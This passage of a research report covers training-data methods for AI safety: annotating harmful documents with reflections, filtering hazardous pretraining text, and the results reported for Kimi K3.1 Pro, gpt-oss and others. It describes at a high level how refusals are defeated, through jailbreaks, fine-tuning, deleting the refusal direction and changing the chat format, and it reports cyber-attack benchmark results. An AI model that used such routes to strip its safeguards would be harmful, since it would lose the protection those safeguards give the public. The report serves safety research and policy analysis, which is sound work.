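Minder and colleagues trained five versions of a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, and five of a model with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens.

| Version | Harmful documents | Reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Kept | None |
| Filtered | Excluded from the loss | None |
| Early | Kept | Throughout pretraining |
| Late | Kept | Only in the final stage |
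| Early and late | Kept | Throughout, then again in the final stage |

The ordinary, filtered and early versions received their documents in the same order and identical batches. To keep the batches identical, the filtered version still processed the harmful documents but learned nothing from them. The late version first trained like the ordinary one. In its final stage, it saw the annotated documents again with their reflections, and only the reflections counted towards the loss. The early and late versions therefore learned to predict the same set of tokens at different times. All five versions then went through the same post-training.

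The match was imperfect because the late version's final stage took about 73,000 steps at the larger scale, compared with 25,000 in ordinary training. It took more steps since each annotated document had its own training sequence.

The filtered version is also a poor test of filtering. When Claude Opus 4.6 re-scored 975 documents that the classifier had given the highest harm score, it confirmed only 2.7% and judged 61% to be harmless. The classifier's typical mistakes included flagging source code and safety data sheets. Such errors matter little when they only add an unnecessary reflection, but in a filter they cause a lot of harmless text to be discarded. In an online discussion of their preliminary results, Minder and colleagues cited *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that filtering is useful against specific capabilities, but found the case for filtering out general toxicity less clear.

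### Early for values, late for jailbreaks

The researchers measured constitution following with 678 questions, each describing a situation and four possible actions. In one, a town wants more households to compost food scraps. The right answer is to publish the real figures and let people decide, and the wrong ones include enrolling everyone automatically and shaming those who haven't joined. To test whether the values carried over to new situations, the researchers used an existing set of dilemmas in which an AI chooses between two actions, at least one of them risky. They determined each model's choice from the probabilities it gave to the options.

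The table shows how many percentage points the early version gained over the late and ordinary ones.

| Measure | Over late, 1.7B | Over late, 3B | Over ordinary, 1.7B | Over ordinary, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All constitution questions | 9 | About the same | 11 | 12 |
| Hardest constitution questions | 7 | 14 | 6 | 18 |
| Safer choices in dilemmas | 4 | 19 | 2 | 18 |

At the larger scale, reflections added late in training did not improve choices in the dilemmas. The early version also ranked truthfulness and justice as its top values, while the ordinary, filtered and late versions put learning and creativity first.

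The growth from 4 to 19 points is encouraging, because a method that helps only small models would be of little use. But the comparison covers only two scales, which differ in both model size and amount of training. Each version was trained once, and the reported uncertainty doesn't include variation between training runs. The small models also scored only 26% to 37% on the constitution questions, where guessing gives 25%, so they may have been too weak to show a difference that was already there.

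In one category of dilemma, the ordinary model did best, as it was the least likely to resist human attempts to change its behaviour or goals. A developer who cares most about keeping control of a model would want to understand this exception before using the method. The original labels for risky actions were also unreliable. In an audit, only 43% were clearly correct, so the team used only the dilemmas with correct labels. The models ranked the same when all the dilemmas were included.

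All three versions with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than the ordinary and filtered ones, and late reflections worked at least as well as early ones. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent exposure strengthens the refusals learned in post-training. In a preliminary post, they had favoured early reflections for jailbreaks too, until a reader pointed out that the error bars overlapped. They agreed that those tests were close to saturated, with nearly every model doing well.

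The reflections did not make the models refuse more harmless requests, and capabilities were broadly similar across versions. The two versions with late reflections were slightly less capable at the larger scale, which the researchers attribute either to chance or to the model using some of its capacity for the character instead of facts. The unusual final stage, which replaced the ordinary end of pretraining, could also be a cause.

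In further tests at the smaller scale, reflections written as third-person comments or plain summaries did little for constitution following. Reflections also did little when the model learned only the comment and not the harmful document around it. Commenting on only harmful or only harmless documents worked less well than commenting on both.

### Persona binding

A character in the pretraining data becomes the assistant only if post-training connects the two, a step Minder and colleagues call persona binding. For this step they used 300,000 conversations, a tenth of them about safety. Qwen had written the assistant's answers in the same voice as the reflections, citing the constitution.

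To test whether this match was necessary, the team also post-trained the models on the same prompts with their original answers. The early version then lost its large advantage in the dilemmas. Jailbreak resistance also fell. For the version with both early and late reflections, attacks succeeded 39% of the time after training on the original answers, compared with 12% after training on the matching ones.

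Much of the effect appeared only after post-training, so a developer who tested only the base model might have abandoned the method. At the end of pretraining, the early version was only 2.8 points better than the ordinary one on the dilemmas. After both received matching post-training, it was 18.2 points better.

The same model wrote both the reflections and the answers, so they share a style as well as values, and the benefit could come partly from the style. One experiment suggests that content carries over too. The researchers removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, then asked questions to which that article applied. Averaged over five articles, the early version cited the missing article 21% as often as it had after full post-training, while the ordinary version never cited it. The early version must have learned those articles from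 the reflections and then used them when answering as the assistant.

The share of safety conversations in post-training had little effect on the models' values. When the team varied it from 0% to 60%, both versions with early reflections still scored higher on the constitution questions and the dilemmas. Jailbreak resistance improved sharply with the first few per cent of safety conversations and only modestly after that.

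### What further training erased

Minder and colleagues then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples unrelated to safety. Plainly worded harmful requests succeeded about 2% of the time before this training and 20% to 60% of the time after it, depending on the version. Early reflections gave no clear protection against this. All versions also did worse on the constitution questions and dilemmas, though the versions with early reflections still did better than the others.

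Adding 3,000 of the original safety conversations to the chemistry data brought the success rate of harmful requests back to about 2% and restored most of the lost performance on values. A company that fine-tunes its own model can easily do this, but a developer that releases open weights can't make others do it when they fine-tune the model.

Deliberate tampering had a similar effect. The researchers deleted the internal direction associated with refusal and, separately, replaced the usual chat format with a plain one. Both changes broke jailbreak resistance in every version, and the versions with reflections lost the most. The early versions kept their lead on values in both tests, so their values were harder to remove than their refusals. A model that chooses the honest option in a dilemma may still explain how to make veltrine.

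### Frontier scale and heavy reinforcement learning

The largest model in these timing experiments had 3 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model, and post-training used only example conversations. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason and to carry out long tasks, sometimes with as much computation as pretraining. Nobody knows whether persona binding persists after such training. Models this small are also too weak for realistic tests of sabotage or strategic deception, so the evidence on values comes from choices between written options.

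The closest evidence on reinforcement learning covers only material added late. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compared three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about misbehaving AI, and the third was left unchanged. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, using example answers and reinforcement learning but no safety training.

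On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the two sets of documents gave similar results on most tests, and both copies trained on them did at least as well as the unchanged one. The documents may have just made alignment more prominent, regardless of what the AI characters in them did. When the models acted as agents, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

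OpenAI's result is a reason for caution about adding safety material late in training, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning erases every such effect. Anthropic's small Claude models still benefited from constitution documents after reinforcement learning, and those documents explained principles instead of only telling stories about AI. OpenAI used only one kind of document and suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

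OpenAI added the documents after pretraining because this is easier to try safely, which makes developers more likely to adopt it. Its researchers acknowledge that adding material earlier might have more lasting effects. A direct test would put the same reflections early in one large model's training and late in another's, give both models the same heavy reinforcement learning, and compare their behavior in long tasks with tools.

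## What do developers and governments do with these methods?

Developers of large models routinely remove sexual content, abuse material and personal data from their training text. Some also remove knowledge about weapons or hacking, but they rarely publish how strict their filters are or how much the filters change the model. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published an unusually detailed account of removing hacking material from part of the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own test of how well models attack software, the model still solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained with that material. Governments mostly test finished models, and the European Union's code of practice mentions filtering only as one example of a safety measure.

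### Routine removal

Child sexual abuse material is illegal in most countries, and privacy law restricts the use of personal data, so developers must address both in their training data, whether or not they also filter out information about weapons. Removing abuse material and personal data has almost no effect on a model's knowledge of pathogens or software flaws.

According to Google's model card for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from 2025, Google filtered out child sexual abuse material at several stages of data preparation and used automated tools to remove some personal information. The only other filtering the card describes is for quality and safety, in line with Google's policies. Google tested the models with multiple-choice questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and rated their knowledge as low. The models' small size could explain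 this result without any filtering, since the largest has 27 billion weights.

Beam, which the American company Reflection released in November 2026, is far larger. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it has 501 billion weights, about 23 billion of them active for any one token, and Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. Its safety filter dealt only with routine material such as sexual content and personal data. Only about three of the roughly 40 pages in the report's safety chapter concern safety training. Most of the rest cover tests, including some on biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

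Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged over types of harm and turns of conversation. Because the weights are public, users can train the model to stop refusing.

### OpenAI's filters for weapons knowledge

OpenAI has filtered some dangerous knowledge from its pretraining data since at least 2024. According to the GPT-4o system card, published that year, the company used safety classifiers to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with abuse material, hateful content and violence. OpenAI found that most of its effective safety work happened after pretraining, because filtering cannot deal with harms that depend on context, and it described filtering as an additional layer of defence.

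In August 2025 OpenAI reused the GPT-4o filters for gpt-oss, its two open-weight reasoning models, focusing particularly on hazardous biological knowledge. The model card describes this in one sentence and doesn't give the threshold, the share of text removed or results for an unfiltered version.

OpenAI did publish a test of what an attacker could do with the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, its researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and let it browse the web for the biology tasks. The resulting model was less capable than o3, OpenAI's leading closed reasoning model at the time, and stayed below the level that OpenAI classes as high risk. It was at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. The test helps in deciding whether to release the weights, but it can't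 show how much the filter contributed, because a model of that size might have stayed below the same level without the filter.

Measuring the filter's contribution would require training a second model on unfiltered data. Researchers can afford this for a small model, but a company would have to repeat the most expensive stage of training to evaluate a safeguard it probably intends to keep anyway. Companies also have a reason to keep the filter itself secret, because someone who knows the classifier and its threshold can adjust a poisoned page until it passes. That doesn't explain why a company would withhold the share of text removed or the effect on test scores.

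### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Comparing filtered and unfiltered versions of a model takes less compute when the filtering happens late in training, because both versions can start from the same pretrained model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, the company's 2.8-trillion-weight model from July 2026, with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

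During this work Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company traced the improvement to security-related text in the midtraining data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks. Moonshot launched the model on 23 October, and TechNode reported on 5 November that the weights were available to download (*Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

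Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint. With the software's usual protections switched on, it had to write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to make a program run the attacker's commands. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. The table combines Maier's figures with figures for two other open-weight models, which come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

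| Model | Tasks solved | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 of 21 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 of 21 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 of 21 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking material kept | 90.5% | 19 of 21 |

Neither Maier nor Constantin gives the number of tasks. But all four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the test probably had 21 tasks or a multiple of that. If it had 21, removing the material lowered the model's score by two tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

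Even taken at face value, the effect was small compared with that of the rest of the training. Without the hacking material, K3.1 Pro gained 47.7 percentage points over K3. It would have gained 57.2 with the material, so the removal reduced the improvement by about a sixth. The rest must have come from training that Moonshot considered harmless, presumably largely from general coding. This fits O'Brien's earlier worry that knowledge of cyberattacks would be hard to separate from ordinary software engineering.

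Allowing three attempts makes the gap look smaller than it is. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a score of 90.5% would mean that about 54% of single attempts succeeded, and 81.0% would mean about 42%. The difference might matter to an attacker who risks detection with each failure, but would hardly matter to one who can keep trying.

### What the comparison cannot show

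The Kimi result is weak evidence about filtering from the start of pretraining, because K3 had already been pretrained. If K3's data included the usual web pages about software flaws, K3.1 Pro kept what K3 had learned from them. Rathi and Radford's token filters were much less effective when filtering began partway through training, and Moonshot began filtering even later.

It also doesn't show whether the midtraining text or the reinforcement learning tasks mattered more. Two more versions, each with only one of the two removed, would answer this. If nearly all the effect came from the reinforcement learning tasks, the case would hardly be evidence about filtering text.

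It is equally unclear how much useful capability the model lost. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, it scored 61.2%, compared with 55.95% for K3. These results show that a model can lose some hacking practice and still be among the best at programming. But they only compare the released model with K3 and competitors. Measuring how the removal affected coding would require scores for the version that kept the hacking material. A loss would be most likely in defensive security work, such as finding a flaw to repair it.

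The comparison also did not test what happens when someone trains the model further. Anyone with enough hardware could add security tasks back. Training a model with 2.8 trillion weights is too expensive for casual users, but a state or a large criminal group could pay for it.

### Outside tests of Kimi

In July 2026, before Moonshot made the cuts, the US government's centre for AI standards (CAISI, 2026) and the UK AI Security Institute tested K3 on ExploitBench. This is a public set of 41 tasks based on flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model most capable at hacking, scored 24%. But K3 never gained full control of the target program, which the strongest models did in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the tasks.

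On 8 December 2026 the UK's AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, which used three simulated computer networks to compare the new model with Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level, and it refused none of the tasks.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in the easiest network, K3.1 Pro completed a 23-step attack that started inside the network in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in 2. In a harder version that began outside the network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in 10 attempts and Mythos 5 never did. A successful run cost about $42. Both models failed all 12 attempts at a third network that had no known weaknesses, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into it in every completed run. Real attacks would be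 harder, because the test networks had no active defenders and raising an alarm had no consequences.

These tests do not check Moonshot's figure of 81.0%, because the institute did not test exploit development or a version of the model that had kept the hacking material. They do show that K3.1 Pro was still very capable at cyberattacks after the removal. It might have done better without the removal, but nobody outside the company can tell.

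The results are also broadly consistent with Moonshot's rationale for the release. The company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and argued that closed models at least three months old were still ahead. Mythos 5 was four and a half months old when K3.1 Pro was released, and the two performed about equally well. Moonshot also says that open models help defenders, such as teams that check old software nobody else reviews.

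OpenAI used a similar comparison with existing models when it released gpt-oss. Such a standard limits how much one release adds to what attackers can already use, but it sets no upper limit on danger, because each improvement in closed models permits a more dangerous open model a few months later. The standard also treats a closed model with monitoring as equivalent to one that anyone can run in private, even though the institute had to switch off Mythos 5's safeguards for its tests and did not have to modify K3.1 Pro.

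### Official reports and rules

Official reports treat filtering as one safeguard among several. In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues include data curation among the layers of protection that can be combined so that a failure in one does less damage. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, by Isabella Duan and colleagues (August 2026), groups current practice into five safeguards: filtering and post-training, which change the model; monitoring and access control, which apply once people use it; and evaluations before release, which inform the decision to deploy it.

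Once the weights are public, only the filter and whatever the developer learned from testing before release remain.

The main European rules let developers choose whether to filter training data. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, signatories commit to safety measures that can withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. The code's list of example measures starts with filtering and cleaning training data, and also includes monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and releasing it in stages.

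The code does not specify which subjects to remove or how accurate filters must be. Its example of data to filter is text that could teach a model to write out reasoning that misrepresents how it reached an answer, which concerns the model's propensities rather than weapons. A company that releases open weights would struggle to meet the fine-tuning requirement by filtering alone, because researchers restored the missing abilities of filtered protein models for less than $80.

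Companies report routine removal separately on the code's documentation form, describing how they handle illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent and unlawfully processed personal data. They keep this information for regulators and do not have to publish it. They also send reports on safety measures to the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary only where the risks make one necessary. Regulators may therefore learn more about filters than outside researchers do.

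China may regulate AI hacking capabilities more directly. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that, a week before the Kimi launch, the government proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, along with restrictions on AI tools for finding software flaws. The draft was still open for comment. If the final rules cover downloadable models, Chinese developers would have a legal reason to remove hacking skills, but a rule about what a model can do would not require them to filter data.

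### Should developers invest in filtering?

One argument for filtering as a first layer is that it takes little computation. The two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1% to the computation of a training run. Filtering can also stop some attacks that get past later layers. Suppose a company's monitoring stops 95 of every 100 attempts to get the veltrine recipe from a closed model, and filtering makes half of the remaining answers useless. Attackers would then succeed in 2.5 of every 100 attempts instead of 5.

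That calculation depends on the filter making answers useless, and Anthropic's experience on this point is discouraging. In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had not relied on filtering against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a relatively small effect on what the models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results, and going further would probably have removed so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do their own research with tools. Anthropic had also tried filtering the material that reached its models through tools, but did not find this reassuring enough. The company prefers to check conversations with classifiers, which it can update when a new attack appears.

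A co-author of *Deep Ignorance* welcomed Wei's account but wanted the evidence behind it. Wei had not said how accurate the filters were, whether Anthropic replaced the removed pages with harmless science, how much related knowledge the models lost, or whether the tests used exam questions or realistic tasks. The replacement text matters because, in the co-author's experience, adding general biology text prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

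Wei's account doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's published experiment, in which filtering lowered a small model's accuracy on dangerous questions by less than three percentage points. That effect could easily seem small to someone judging whether a far stronger model can help build a weapon. But without figures from the larger models, outsiders can't tell whether filtering stopped working as models grew or Anthropic judged it by a stricter standard.

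There is a reasonable case, then, for developers of closed models to focus on monitoring first. The co-author accepted that companies like Anthropic can debate the trade-off because they have other safeguards, but argued that developers of open-weight models cannot rely on such safeguards.

A filter can reassure a developer of open-weight models too much, an objection that O'Brien's reassessment supports. The filter does harm if a company publishes weights it would otherwise have kept private and the filter then fails. The danger is greatest when the company reports the reduction in hazardous ability but not the ability that remains. Moonshot published both numbers, and a reader who sees 81.0% is unlikely to conclude that the model is safe. A company that says it "filtered hazardous data" without giving a score provides no such warning.

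The two sides agree more about material with few legitimate uses outside AI safety. Wei did not rule out filtering papers on how developers control and monitor their models, since most users would lose little if a model had never read them. This is close to Tice's proposal to withhold the details of tests and oversight.

Experiments could settle part of the disagreement about weapons knowledge. EleutherAI and Geodesic have wanted to measure how the effects of filtering change with model size, but the co-author wrote that they lacked the computing power. A large AI company has enough for such a study, and Anthropic may already have some of the results.
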